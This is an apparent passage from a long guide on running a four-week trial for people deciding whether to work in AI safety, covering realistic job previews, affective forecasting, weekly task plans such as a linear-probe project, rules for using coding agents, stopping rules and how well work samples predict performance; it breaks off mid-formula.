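In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. Some teams at frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, reported that their processes had "completely changed" in three years. Teams were moving towards coding agents (AI systems that write, run and correct code with limited human direction) that implement entire features on their own.

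When an agent writes most of the code, people spend less time typing and more time specifying what they want, checking the output and judging whether the result means anything. According to the interviews, experienced engineers do this much better than beginners. They notice when an agent's code is poorly designed and tell it what to fix, whereas junior engineers often accept the code and build on it until someone has to rewrite it all. Most participants in a career trial will be beginners, so some may enjoy working with an agent because they do not see what is wrong with its code. They would find the job less pleasant once they did.

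"Coding and experiments" is therefore too broad for a single row in 2026. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the 18 hours consist of three hours of writing code by hand and 15 hours of instructing an agent, reading its code, looking for mistakes and interpreting results. A participant who rates the first activity at 8 and the rest at 5 would average 5.5 for those hours instead of 7, and their average for the whole week would fall from about 6.4 to 5.7. The average would rise for a participant who dislikes typing code but loves finding out why a surprising result is wrong. The trial tasks need rules on the use of agents partly because someone who writes every line by hand is rating a job that fewer and fewer people do.

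The working week will probably keep changing. The organisations that MATS Research interviewed expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years, and to place more value on research taste, the ability to pick promising questions and scope projects sensibly. Most technical organisations expected people who create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years. If they are right, the example's three hours for generating ideas may be too low for someone starting the job in 2028. But these forecasts come from a synthesis of managers' and funders' impressions, and MATS Research had not formally checked how well its similar 2024 report had held up. The interviews also don't estimate how many hours each kind of work will take. A participant who wants numbers could ask a working researcher to go through last week's calendar and separate the time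 spent writing code from the time spent checking it.

Governance work needs a different sheet. The interviewees, fewer of whom worked in governance, said it consists largely of explaining technical matters to non-experts in meetings, memos, briefs and reports. It also involves getting along with people who disagree, accepting partial wins and persisting through frustrating processes. Someone who rates meetings at 4 should find out how many hours of them a policy job involves before going further.

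### Whether an honest description helps

Showing participants a real week is a form of realistic job preview, which describes a job accurately, including its bad parts, before someone commits to it. Employers have used such previews for decades, and psychologists have tested them in many experiments. Most of the experiments compare recruits who received a preview with those who did not, and measure how many withdraw from the hiring process, what they expect of the job and how long they stay.

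*Effects of realistic job previews on multiple organizational outcomes* (Phillips, 1998) is a meta-analysis of 40 studies. People who received previews had lower initial expectations, performed better, and were less likely to withdraw during recruitment or leave the job. A 2011 meta-analysis by Earnest, Allen and Landis covered 52 studies, according to Morgan's *Let's Get Real*.

Realistic job previews have small effects. QIC-WD, a US centre for research on the child welfare workforce, summarised four meta-analyses in *Realistic Job Previews* (2020) and called the effect on retention and performance "very modest". The summary also reports that recruits understand their role modestly better, have lower expectations and find the employer less attractive. Single studies can easily miss effects of this size. *Too legit to quit?* (2015), a study of call-centre employees, found differences in turnover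 in the expected direction, but they were too small to be statistically significant.

One standard explanation for why previews reduce turnover is self-selection, in which people who learn that a job would not suit them drop out before starting. If this were the main effect, previews should increase withdrawal, but Phillips found a decrease. Earnest and colleagues put more weight on honesty. In QIC-WD's account of their findings, a preview makes the employer seem honest, which suggests to recruits that it cares about them. Earnest and colleagues also found that previews reduced turnover slightly more when recruits received them after being hired, which is hard to explain by people dropping out beforehand.

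This limits what the organiser of a career trial can learn from the research. Someone choosing a field has no employer yet, so loyalty towards an honest company will not help them. Lower turnover is also the wrong measure, because a trial that leads an unsuited person to stay out of the field has worked. On the other hand, many of the recruits in these experiments presumably needed a job and could not be choosy. A volunteer who already has a job can leave more easily, so an honest description might lead more people to withdraw from a career trial than from a hiring process. No one has tested this directly in AI safety.

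Employers' research also tends to treat lower expectations as a success. In *Implementing realistic job previews and expectation-lowering procedures*, Buckley, Mobbs and colleagues compared previews with a general procedure for lowering the expectations of newly hired telemarketers, and found that both lowered expectations. A general warning takes little effort, but it would be a poor substitute for the sheet. Someone who expects 15 hours of meetings a week and learns that there are six should raise their estimate of the job, and telling them to expect less would make that estimate less accurate.

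One experiment comes closer to the choice that trial participants face, because its videos described a whole profession instead of one employer. In *Great expectations in academia*, O'Brien and Hebl (2015) recruited 796 late-stage doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in science and engineering and randomly assigned them to watch an eight-minute video about academic jobs, a similar video about balancing academic work with family life, or no video. The job video covered topics such as working hours, starting salaries and common tasks. Everyone then took a 30-question test, with half the questions drawn from each video.

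People learned a great deal from the videos. The group participants were in explained 49% of the variation in scores on the job questions and 41% on the family questions. These are very large effects, though the videos contained all the answers and participants took the test straight afterwards.

The results on expectations are harder to interpret. Viewers changed their answers about whether they would need coping strategies, whether academic institutions were honest and whether they would remain in academia. But the people who saw no video did not answer these questions a second time, so there is no comparison group. O'Brien and Hebl also added "As a result of seeing this video" to each statement for the viewers, which could on its own have changed the answers. Viewers' ratings of how accurate their expectations were did not change significantly. People can apparently learn many new facts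 about a career without much change in how well they think they understand it. This is a good reason to have participants write down their guesses first, because a written guess of 12 hours is hard to explain away when the answer is three.

Learning the facts about a job may not change whether people pursue it. *College Students and Career Aspirations* surveyed undergraduates at a large US public university, who on average saw a 6% chance of becoming a teacher. They generally expected to earn substantially more outside teaching, and overestimated the gap. A randomly chosen group received information about pay and other features of teaching and non-teaching jobs. These students corrected their beliefs, but the information had only small and weak effects on whether they chose education as a minor the following year. Perhaps the facts did not matter much to people who already knew they did not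 want to teach. The result still suggests that spending an afternoon correcting expectations on paper will rarely settle a career decision, and that participants also need to try the tasks.

How organisers describe the job makes some difference. According to QIC-WD, face-to-face job previews reduced overall turnover more than written or video ones, and previews longer than an hour worked slightly better than shorter ones. A conversation of just over an hour with a researcher about their actual calendar would fit both findings and let the participant ask questions.

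### How well people predict their own enjoyment

The other half of the sheet depends on people knowing what they will like. Psychologists call a prediction of one's own future feelings an affective forecast. People usually predict correctly whether something will be pleasant or unpleasant, but they often overestimate how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last. In a 1998 study by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, assistant professors expected a tenure decision to affect their happiness for years by more than it seemed to affect people who had already been through one. A common explanation is that people focus on the event and forget everything else in their days. Someone who imagines being an alignment researcher may similarly focus on having a brilliant idea and forget routine tasks such as adjusting font sizes.

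Other people's reactions can improve these forecasts. In an experiment that Gilbert and colleagues published in 2009, women predicted how much they would enjoy a speed date with a particular man. They were more accurate when they knew how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him than when they had seen his profile and photograph, although most people expected the profile to be more useful. This suggests asking researchers how much they enjoy each activity on the sheet, as well as how long it takes. Answers from researchers with backgrounds similar to the participant's would help most. But a five-minute date is very different from a career, and people's tastes in work may differ more than their tastes in dates, so researchers' ratings should inform but not replace the participant's own.

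Trying the task should be better than either method, because the participant no longer has to imagine it. Perez's experience resembles the change from 5 to 7 in the example. He began with an aversion to the software engineering side of his projects, which he thought might come from insecurity about his coding. The aversion mostly went away once he had dealt with the insecurity. A rating given before the task, or even in the first few days, would have reflected his insecurity more than the work.

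However, ratings after a task also depend on how well it went. In *Attracting prospective STEM teachers using realistic job previews*, 111 university students in science and technology responded to a preview of teaching, then received feedback from experienced teachers and a message about how well they fitted the profession. Students who performed better were more interested in teaching, even after the researchers allowed for their earlier career intentions. Doing well or receiving an encouraging message may have made teaching more appealing, or students with a real affinity for teaching may have performed better. Similarly, someone in an AI safety trial whose experiment happens to work on the first attempt may overrate experimental work.

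Novelty can distort the second ratings too. Some studies of people who change jobs find that satisfaction jumps at first and later falls back, a pattern called the honeymoon-hangover effect, though the evidence is mixed. It is therefore sensible to rate an activity on several days and note each time whether the work was going well. A 7 for coding on a day when nothing runs deserves more trust than a 9 on the day of a breakthrough.

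### How the comparison can mislead

The actual week used for comparison might come from someone unusual. When Nonlinear interviewed Dan Hendrycks in early 2022, he was still a PhD student but did little coding because he spent much of his time managing other people, as he had since the third year of his undergraduate degree. A participant who took his schedule as the standard for doctoral students would badly underestimate the programming. Asking two or three people in the same role to describe a recent week would give a better picture. If their hours differ, the participant can keep a range and check whether the average would change enough to matter.

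Recruiters' descriptions cause a different problem, because they can help participants judge whether they are qualified for a job but reveal little about whether they would enjoy it. BlueDot asked more than ten hiring managers at AI safety organisations what they needed, then published profiles of the candidates they wanted. The research lead, for example, is a recognised expert who scopes questions, chooses methods, organises the work and communicates the findings. The profiles, which BlueDot says are illustrative composites, are useful for preparing an application. But the page doesn't mention hours or the dull parts of the job, and it ends by inviting readers to take BlueDot's own 30-hour course, so it is a poor source for the half of the exercise that covers the actual work. A facilitator who hopes to recruit participants may unintentionally describe the work in the same way, so participants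 should ask what the facilitator put off doing last week.

Vague labels can spoil the sheet even when the schedule is accurate. "Research" could mean Wentworth at a whiteboard, explaining a proof to a colleague assigned to ask questions, or Saunders building an interface for contractors to label data and then checking that they had understood the instructions. Both are alignment research, but the same person could easily rate one at 9 and the other at 3. A label is specific enough if the participant can picture spending the next hour on it, as with "read 200 lines of an agent's code and find out why the accuracy is too high".

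## Choosing tasks for each week

Once participants have an accurate idea of what the working week involves, they need to try the tasks that take up most of it. Hallgren's plan in *EA Job Testing* puts those tasks in a sensible order, although he planned the first week in much more detail than the other three.

### Hallgren's sequence

The first task depends on the role. Someone who wants to do machine-learning work implements an unfamiliar algorithm, then does a follow-up task, which Hallgren does not specify. Someone who wants to become a research scientist reads three papers, uses them to come up with a new idea, and outlines a study to pursue it.

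Implementing an algorithm shows whether a person likes turning a description into working code, and how they feel after two hours of hunting for a bug. But the task starts from an empty file and has a clear end, because the program either learns or does not. Working engineers often start from other people's code. They also have to decide which experiment to run first, and work out whether a surprising result is a discovery or a mistake. A participant could enjoy implementing the algorithm without ever trying these parts of the job.

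Reading three papers shows whether someone can put up with dense technical writing and whether questions occur to them as they read. However, nobody tests the outlined idea, so the participant enjoys the hopeful start of a project but skips the stage at which many ideas fail. Someone may well have published the idea already, and a beginner who has read only three papers cannot know this. Spending an hour or two searching for earlier work and then quickly testing the idea's weakest assumption would make the task more like the job.

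Hallgren's suggested reading, now several years old, covers interpretability, debate (in which AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge) and imitative amplification (in which a model learns to imitate a person who is using that model for help). In 2026 a facilitator might instead pick topics from the five exercise sets on alignment science that ARENA wrote after its seventh round. One set covers emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave more widely.

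In week 2 the participant and the facilitator review the first task and choose the next one. Hallgren said he had not yet talked to enough people to know what this week should contain. A sensible rule is to choose the task most likely to change the participant's decision, which may not be the one they would enjoy most. Suppose someone hated implementing the algorithm. If they spent most of their time installing software, they mainly learned that they dislike installing software, and should write another small program on a machine that is already set up. If everything ran smoothly and they were still bored, they would learn little from a similar task and should try analysing someone else's results. Participants who follow their preferences will probably keep choosing whatever went well, and finish the month having tried only the parts of the job they like.

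Besides teamwork, Hallgren wanted week 3 to cover changes in daily life, such as a different routine and a new social circle. Working only in the evenings is a poor test of routine, so the week should include at least one full day of work. It is also a good time to consider whether to move for a job. According to 80,000 Hours, most of the technical jobs are in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, though remote work is becoming more common. Someone who would never move should find out now how many suitable jobs that leaves.

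In week 4, participants reflect, question someone who does the job and discuss how to test themselves further. Hallgren worried that a session with too little structure would be demanding for the facilitator, so participants should arrive with written questions about things they could not try. Asking "What was the last project you gave up on, and how long had you spent on it?" will probably get a more useful answer than asking "Do you like your job?"

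### A four-week plan for a research engineer

The plan below is for someone who can program in Python, has a little machine learning experience and can spare about 10 hours a week. It uses one small project on linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses the numbers inside a language model, as the model processes a sentence, to predict something about that sentence, such as whether it is positive or negative. Safety researchers train similar probes to look for signs of deception.

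| Week | Tasks, with hours | Output | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compare expectations with an engineer's real week (2); write a probe by hand that separates positive from negative film reviews (7); review (1) | A corrected sheet and a working probe | Do they like getting code to work when the goal is clear? |
| 2 | Find out, with a coding agent, whether the probe also works on restaurant reviews (9); review (1) | One graph and a paragraph explaining it | Do they still like it when nobody has given them the answer? |
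| 3 | Spend one full day checking a partner's code and results (6); fix the mistakes that the partner found in theirs (3); review (1) | A list of mistakes and a corrected graph | Do they like a whole day of this, with someone else involved? |
| 4 | Write a two-page report (4); run one more check that a reader asks for (2); question an engineer (1.5); rate the activities again and plan the next step (2.5) | The report and a second set of ratings | Has anything changed what they want to do next? |

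Many people have trained probes on film reviews, so in week 1 the facilitator knows roughly what accuracy to expect. In week 2, if accuracy drops on restaurant reviews, the participant has to find out whether the probe picked up on film words such as "gripping" instead of approval in general, or whether the code has a bug. The partner in week 3 has worked on the same question independently, so they can compare results and investigate any disagreement.

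The restaurant question takes up 24 of the 40 hours, counting the day spent on the partner's version. That is close to what TARA's teaching assistant estimated for a proposed programme that would give students a week to catch up on the material and do a research project. He expected the organisers to have to supply very specific projects of about 20 to 30 hours, with concrete goals and support, because students would otherwise feel lost. Even then, he expected students to have time for little more than quick initial explorations. The plan therefore gives the participant a question instead of asking them to find one.

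Probes suit a 10-hour week because the experiments are fast. *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, a guide for beginners, says that people who know the basics should be able to run simple experiments on small models within minutes, compared with hours or days in normal machine learning. But a participant who always gets an answer within minutes will get too favorable an impression of the job. At least one experiment in week 2 should run overnight, perhaps on a larger model, so that the participant has to wait until morning to learn whether it worked.

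An experienced software engineer may find the probe too easy and could instead spend weeks 2 and 3 on a real bug in an open-source machine-learning library. 80,000 Hours reports that one hiring manager at Anthropic would immediately want to interview anyone who could fix a very serious bug in a major library with a few weeks' work. Nobody should expect to manage that in 20 hours, but even a minor bug involves reading strangers' code and waiting for a maintainer to reply.

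### Changes for other roles

A research scientist and a governance researcher can keep the same weekly questions and change the tasks.

| Week | Research scientist | Governance researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read three papers on one topic, form an idea and outline a study | Read a proposal to make AI companies report serious incidents, and explain it on one page to an official with no technical background |
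| 2 | Search for earlier work, then test the idea's weakest assumption | Read the best objections to the proposal and turn the page into a recommendation |
| 3 | Criticise a partner's outline and answer the partner's criticism | Meet a partner who argues for the other side, and agree on a text that both can accept |
| 4 | Drop, revise or keep the idea, and defend the choice to a researcher | Cut the recommendation to half a page, and ask a policy researcher what became of their last proposal |

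The research scientist chooses their own question, because choosing is a large part of the job. Many will choose badly, which does no harm if a researcher explains why in week 4. Anyone who cannot come up with an idea in week 1 could judge someone else's instead. For its summer 2026 round, MATS gave applicants an exercise of this kind, the "nanobot scenario", in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, about 394 of the roughly 600 experimental research applicants at that stage took it. An exercise like this tests judgement separately from programming, which helps people who suspect they would enjoy only one of them.

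Theoretical research takes longer to test. 80,000 Hours suggests spending perhaps 10 to 100 hours reading about a topic and another 10 to 100 trying to come up with new ideas on it. At 10 hours a week, that is two to 20 weeks, so a four-week trial falls near the short end. Someone who has no ideas after 20 hours of trying has learned how that feels, but can't conclude much about whether ideas would come later.

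The governance tasks let people try writing for non-experts and reaching compromises, which take up much of the real job. But participants won't experience the long waits, because they can agree on a text with a partner in an afternoon, while a government may take years over the same text and then abandon it.

### A version for someone working alone

80,000 Hours says many people find independent learning tough because it offers much less structure and mentorship. The people who finished TARA's 2025 course put their chance of completing the ARENA curriculum on their own at 41.8% on average, and nine of the 19 put theirs at 30% or lower. A solo participant's chance of finishing a four-week plan is probably higher, because the curriculum is far longer and people who sign up for a group course may be unusually reliant on one.

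For week 1, a solo participant can use ARENA's free online exercises. ARENA designed each alignment science set to take one to two days, which is roughly the hours available in one week of the trial. Participants in ARENA 8.0 found that some sets were too long to finish comfortably in a day, so it makes sense to stop after about eight hours, even if the set is unfinished.

Weeks 2 and 3 can copy a fellowship application. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29*, Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, working on a problem of their choice. They then submitted a write-up and an executive summary, for which he allowed up to two extra hours. He also linked to successful write-ups from earlier rounds. Someone can do this without applying, and the time limit and examples provide some of the structure that a course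 would. A friend who programs can check the code.

Participants who prefer to reproduce a published result should ask someone experienced which paper to pick. 80,000 Hours gives this advice to people who plan to spend more than about 100 hours on a replication, but an unsuitable paper would use up a 40-hour trial even faster.

Solo participants still need to talk to someone who does the job. In week 1, they should ask several people for a half-hour call, because some will not reply and others will be busy until week 4.

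### How ARENA and TARA order their weeks

ARENA's full-time weeks and TARA's Saturdays cover much of the same material at very different speeds.

| Topic | ARENA 8.0, 2026 | TARA, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals of neural networks | 25–29 May, optional | Weeks 1–3, after an optional preparation week |
| Transformers, the design behind most language models, and interpretability | 1–5 June | Weeks 4–8 |
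| Reinforcement learning, or training by reward | 8–12 June | Left out |
| Evaluations, or tests of how models behave and what they can do | 15–19 June | Weeks 9–11 |
| Project | 22–26 June | Weeks 12–14 |

TARA covered about one ARENA day a week. At that pace the whole curriculum would have taken 25 weeks, so the organisers left out reinforcement learning. Several participants then asked for it, and TARA included it in its first round of 2026, which ran from 7 March to 13 June.

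Both courses leave most of the open-ended work until the end. In ARENA 8.0, the project week also included careers sessions, though a hackathon gave participants another chance to run a small project of their own. This order makes sense for teaching, because people need to learn the tools before using them, but it is the wrong order for a career trial. Someone who joined TARA on 1 March to find out whether they liked research would not have started a project until mid-May.

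The Better Futures Fellowship, a remote part-time programme, is explicitly for people deciding whether to focus on improving the long-run future. It also begins with discussion, which takes about five hours a week for five weeks, and then has a four-week project at five to 10 hours a week. The total is 45 to 65 hours, not much more than the plan above. Starting with discussion suits people deciding whether a topic matters enough to work on, since they can partly settle this by arguing about it, but it is less suitable for people who are unsure about the daily work.

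Nineteen of TARA's 21 participants finished. Their refundable A$150 deposit may have helped, but nobody ran the same course without a deposit, and the sum is small compared with about 140 hours of work. ARENA 8.0 retained 26 of its 27 participants, who had already set aside several weeks to be in London.

People should be free to stop a career trial early. An organiser who wants a deposit could therefore return it to everyone who hands in final ratings, including people who stop in week 2 and explain why. Participants who disliked the work would then have a reason to say so instead of leaving without explanation.

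### Exercises with known answers

Participants on both courses spend most of their time on set exercises. Someone else has already chosen the question, made sure it has an answer, divided the work into steps and decided what participants need to know first. A teaching assistant can help anyone who gets stuck. People enjoy good exercises much as they enjoy good puzzles, because they make steady progress and know that a solution exists.

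Researchers have none of these assurances. They may spend three weeks on a question before realising that it was badly posed, and they can't look up whether their result is right. One participant in ARENA 8.0, describing a day spent building the language model GPT-2 from scratch, felt they had "learned months of work in just a few hours". Researchers rarely get that feeling from their own projects, because no one has done the months of work beforehand. Loving the exercises is good evidence that someone would love learning about machine learning, but weaker evidence that they would love research. Someone who finds worksheets tedious might still enjoy working on a problem of their own.

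ARENA's evaluations week is weak evidence that people respond differently when the right answer is less obvious. Participants said they got less immediate feedback on whether their work was on track, and some wanted to know what distinguishes a strong evaluation from a weak one, a question evaluation researchers have to answer for themselves. Only one of the 26 named this part of the course as their favourite, compared with nine for interpretability and eight for reinforcement learning. But participants also found the exercises less polished than earlier ones, which may fully explain their response. In the previous round, four of 29 chose evaluations.

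A trial still needs one set exercise to check that the participant can do the basics. In the four-week plan, this exercise takes seven hours. The time limit matters because participants who fall behind may rate the pace instead of the work. In ARENA 8.0, some people reported finishing only about half of the intended interpretability material.

### Facilitators and partners

Hallgren thought the benefits of a facilitator outweighed the drawbacks. A facilitator from the field can keep the tasks relevant, steer participants towards a speciality and notice early when the course is going badly. However, the organisers need researchers' time, take longer to get started and have to run the trial in batches instead of letting people begin whenever they like.

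Based on TARA's figures, teaching would cost roughly A$560 per person. TARA (2026) advertised a teaching role at A$80 an hour for about 13 hours a week, or A$14,560 over 14 weeks, and planned for each teaching assistant to guide about 26 participants in the first round of that year.

A career trial could cost less. Suppose a facilitator gives each of six participants half an hour a week and meets the whole group for another hour each week. Over four weeks that is 16 hours, or A$1,280 at the same rate, about A$213 per participant. However, TARA's teachers need strong machine-learning skills and a good knowledge of the curriculum but don't have to work in alignment research, and someone who does may not have 16 hours to spare. A teacher could run the weekly reviews, with a working researcher joining in week 1 to talk about the real working week and in week 4 to discuss the participants' questions.

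Hallgren also wanted facilitators to be free to change the tasks, partly because nobody yet knew which ones worked best. But when every participant does something different, organisers cannot easily tell whether a bad week was due to the person or the task. They could give everyone in the same role the same task in week 1, then let them choose from a few prepared projects in week 2. After their first course, in which participants chose their own projects, TARA's organisers thought ready-made project proposals were worth testing.

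In ARENA 8.0, many participants called pair programming the most valuable format for the material, but opinions varied more about it than about any other part of the programme. The organisers ask participants to fill in a two-minute form each day and use the answers to pair them with the people they work with best. TARA changed the pairs every week, expecting a mix of experience to help, but some participants felt that the difference in skill held them back, and not everyone was fully engaged.

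A good partner can make dull work pleasant, so a participant who spends all four weeks with someone they like may be rating the partner rather than the work. In the plan, participants therefore do most of the work alone and spend one day on a partner's code. After that day, they can also ask themselves whether they would have enjoyed the same task alone. Carefully matched partners make a course better, but they give a misleading impression of future colleagues, who are rarely matched by an algorithm.

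### Rules for coding agents

Agentic coding was among the topics that ARENA 8.0 participants most often asked the organisers to add. A trial that bans coding agents would leave out a growing part of the job, while one that allows them everywhere would have a different problem. An agent can probably finish most set exercises in minutes, leaving the participant with almost nothing to rate. For the research engineer's plan, these rules would let participants try both kinds of work:

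1. In week 1, write the main algorithm by hand. An agent may install software and explain error messages.
2. From week 2, use an agent as freely as a working engineer would.
3. Before each experiment, write down the expected result and what would count against it.
4. Read all the code that affects the result, and try at least one check that could expose a mistake. For the probe, the participant can shuffle the positive and negative labels at random and train it again. With equal numbers of each label, accuracy on new reviews should fall to about 50%, so a score of 80% would point to a bug.
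5. Write the explanation of the results without an agent.
6. Record the hours spent writing code, instructing the agent and checking its output, and rate each activity separately.

One reason for banning agents in week 1 is that someone who has written a probe by hand is more likely to notice when an agent has written a bad one. The ban also lets participants rate programming itself and compare that with their rating for supervising an agent.

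Employers need stricter rules on AI use because they are grading people. In its research-taste exercise, MATS labeled applicants "Cheated" if they were flagged for misusing AI tools. A private trial isn't graded, but a participant who lets an agent interpret the results will still be rating a job they haven't done.

### What a few weeks cannot reproduce

Researchers can go months without feedback, but participants in a short trial get it quickly. 80,000 Hours says that a PhD typically takes four to six years and involves working alone for long periods with very little supervision or feedback, which some people thrive on and others find extremely difficult. A participant who talks to a facilitator every week cannot find out which group they belong to. Cancelling these talks would not help much, because the participant would still know that the trial was about to end.

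Failure also has smaller consequences in a trial than in a research job. If a nine-hour experiment fails, the participant has lost a weekend, but a researcher whose project fails after eight months may have lost a publication and the case for their next grant. A facilitator could choose a question that will probably produce a dull or negative result, and some participants would discover that they don't mind. Four weeks is too short to find out whether people who tolerate small failures also tolerate large ones.

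The same applies to rejection. In week 4 the participant responds to a reader who wants another check, but that reader is trying to help. Conference reviewers and hiring managers turn people down, sometimes after months of work. A researcher could show participants the reviews of a rejected paper and describe what they did next. Hearing about rejection is a weak substitute for experiencing it, but it's better than leaving it out.

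A weekly task can't test how someone would handle job insecurity. 80,000 Hours says that a shortage of managers makes jobs in technical safety difficult to get. Many of the positions open to newcomers are fellowships of about three months, so newcomers may have to start looking for their next position soon after they begin. Participants can at least work out how long they could live without a salary, and ask themselves whether they would still want the career if it took a year of applications to enter. For someone with children or little savings, the answers could matter more than whether they enjoyed the four-week trial.

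People who like the short tasks can try a longer part-time placement. SPAR's spring 2026 round ran from 16 February to 16 May and offered more than 130 remote projects with mentors, including some in governance and security. Three months is long enough for a project to go wrong gradually, so participants can see how they cope with that without resigning from their jobs.

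## Judging the result and deciding what to do next

At the end of week 4, most participants will probably judge the trial too much by its last few days. Someone whose experiment first worked on the final Thursday will remember the month more fondly than someone whose experiment worked early and then broke. Short notes from every session give a fairer picture, especially if the participant decided beforehand how to use them.

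### A two-minute note after each session

The two-minute daily form that ARENA (2026) uses to match programming partners is a good model. A career trial can ask for three ratings from 0 to 10 after each session:

1. How much did I enjoy this session?
2. How difficult was it?
3. How much would I want to do more of the same work tomorrow?

Participants should also write down the task, whether it went well and who was with them. The third rating is included because people can enjoy a session without wanting another, or want another without having enjoyed it. Someone may have a miserable evening looking for a bug and still want to go back to it, or enjoy an afternoon reading a friend's code but not want to do it again.

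It helps to note briefly anything outside the work that might have affected the ratings. LawrenceC (2023), in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, points out that people often underrate their skill and fit when depressed and greatly overrate them when manic. Even hunger can make someone feel worse about their prospects. A participant who slept badly all week should not treat that week's ratings as conclusive evidence of whether alignment research suits them.

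### Writing the stopping rule first

The participant should write a stopping rule before the first session, stating which results would make them end the trial early and what they would do after each result if they finish it. By week 3, they will find reasons to excuse low ratings if they have told all their friends about a new career, or reasons to quit if they are tired.

The rule also keeps people from giving too much weight to one bad evening. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of sessions are bad for someone who suits the work and 70% are bad for someone who does not. Both do four sessions a week and consider stopping after two weeks.

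| Rule for the first eight sessions | Suited people who stop | Unsuited people who stop |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after any bad session | 94% | Over 99% |
| Stop if at least five are bad | 6% | 81% |
| Stop if at least six are bad | 1% | 55% |

Quitting after the first bad session would remove nearly everyone, so it would barely distinguish the two groups. Waiting for five bad sessions separates them fairly well. The calculation overstates how well this works because it treats each session as independent, when a single bug can ruin three evenings in a row. The rule should therefore require the bad sessions to come from at least two different tasks.

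A complete rule for someone choosing between research engineering and their present job might read:

"A session is bad if my wish to continue is below 4. I will stop after week 2 if at least five of eight sessions were bad, across at least two tasks. If I finish, I will apply for research engineer jobs if my wish to continue averages at least one point higher than in my present job. Otherwise I will stay where I am for a year."

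To use this rule, the participant has to rate some ordinary days in their present job too. At least one possible result must lead to a different choice, as in the earlier example of what a trial is worth. It helps to give a copy of the rule to the facilitator or a friend. The participant can break the rule for a good reason, such as illness, but should write the reason down.

The rule leaves out whether the participant felt competent, because a beginner who feels incompetent may still suit the work.

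### Finding the cause of a low rating

These invented notes come from someone following the research engineer's plan.

| Task | Alone or with a partner | Did it go well? | Difficulty | Enjoyment | Wish to continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the probe | Alone | No | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| Writing the probe | Alone | Yes | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Testing it on restaurant reviews | Alone | No | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Testing it on restaurant reviews | Alone | No | 5 | 6 | 8 |
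| Checking a partner's code | Partner | Yes | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Fixing mistakes in their own | Alone | Yes | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Writing the report | Alone | Yes | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Running one more check | Alone | Yes | 4 | 7 | 8 |

Enjoyment averages 5.5, but the ratings range from 2 to 9, and the reasons for the low ones differ. The first evening had a low enjoyment rating and a difficulty rating of 9, and enjoyment rose as the work got easier, so this looks like a beginner's difficulty. The two sessions on restaurant reviews are more encouraging than their enjoyment ratings, because the participant wanted to carry on even though nothing was working.

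The participant disliked writing the report even though it was easy and went well. They were also alone, so neither difficulty nor other people can explain the dislike, and they may simply dislike writing reports. One session is weak evidence, so they could write another page on a different day before deciding. If the second page is just as dull, they should ask how much writing the jobs they are considering involve.

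Beth Barnes was running an evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center when she sent LawrenceC an account of her early setbacks. During one research internship, she did not understand her supervisor's code and spent most of the summer on what she thought was a problem with the algorithm. It was actually a simple bug she had introduced at the start. She concluded that she was not suited to technical research. She later felt much better about her coding when she found that simple tools she understood were easier to debug than sophisticated libraries she did not. It also helped to discover, while pair programming at a bootcamp, that she was not much slower than people with a reputation for being good at coding.

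Daily notes from that summer would have shown high difficulty, little success and the same obstacle week after week. They would have been evidence about one bug in unfamiliar code, but only weak evidence about research. A trial can address this by changing the obstacle while keeping the kind of work the same, for example by giving the participant a smaller program they can understand completely. If they still dislike the work when they know what to try next, inexperience is less likely to be the reason.

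However, experienced researchers get stuck too, and someone who hates every hour of being stuck should take that seriously. It also matters whether they had ideas to test, because working through a list of possible causes is a large part of the job. Some people instead change lines of code at random and hope, a habit Barnes learned to recognise in herself, but this can be unlearned.

A participant with a poor partner gives low ratings to shared tasks and higher ratings to similar work done alone. They can repeat the shared task alone or with someone else. Partners with unequal skills can still work well together. One software developer was often the weaker partner at ARBOx but found the experience valuable because the stronger partners were patient and explained things.

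Facilitators can have the same effect as partners. Barnes, who later managed people on extended work trials, thought their results depended heavily on whether they worked from the office and how much energy she put into managing them. If ratings fall in a week when the facilitator is away, the participant may have disliked the lack of help more than the tasks.

The effect of good company is harder to notice because nobody complains about it. In the notes above, the day with a partner has the highest score for enjoyment but only a 4 for wish to continue. The participant probably liked the partner more than checking code. This can happen to a whole cohort. ARENA's participants rated their enjoyment of the exercises at 8.1 out of 10 but the shared office's contribution to their experience at 9.4, and many praised the conversations over lunch and dinner. The ratings come from different questions,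 so the gap is weak evidence, but it suggests that someone could easily finish a bootcamp having enjoyed the company more than the work.

It is reasonable to want to work with people one likes, but liking them doesn't show that the participant enjoys alignment work, because an operations manager at the same organisation would have the same colleagues. To find out whether they enjoy the tasks too, the participant can spend a full day on them alone, without messaging the group, and see whether they want to do it again.

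### How far the result predicts performance

Participants will also want to know whether they were any good. In *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, Schmidt and Hunter (1998) summarised 85 years of research on hiring methods and gave work samples a correlation of 0.54 with job performance. Hallgren used this figure in *EA Job Testing*. It comes from an earlier meta-analysis, *Validity and Utility of Alternative Predictors of Job Performance* (Hunter and Hunter, 1984), which reported it for selecting people on the basis of current job performance and treated entry-level hiring separately.

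Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, list the 0.54 beside their own estimate of 0.33, which Sackett and others first published in 2022. Their main criticism of the older research is that it often overcorrected for range restriction. People who already have a job usually vary less than people who apply for it, which lowers the correlations observed among employees. Schmidt and Hunter noted that they could not make this correction for work samples, so the drop from 0.54 to 0.33 reflects newer data rather than a change in the correction.

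To see what the revision means for one person, suppose that trial scores and later job performance both follow normal distributions, the familiar bell curve, and that the relationship between them is linear with an even spread. Take someone who scores one standard deviation above average in the trial, which is better than about 84% of participants. If the correlation is *r*, their chance of being above average in the job is

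Φ(*r* ÷ √(1 − *r*²))

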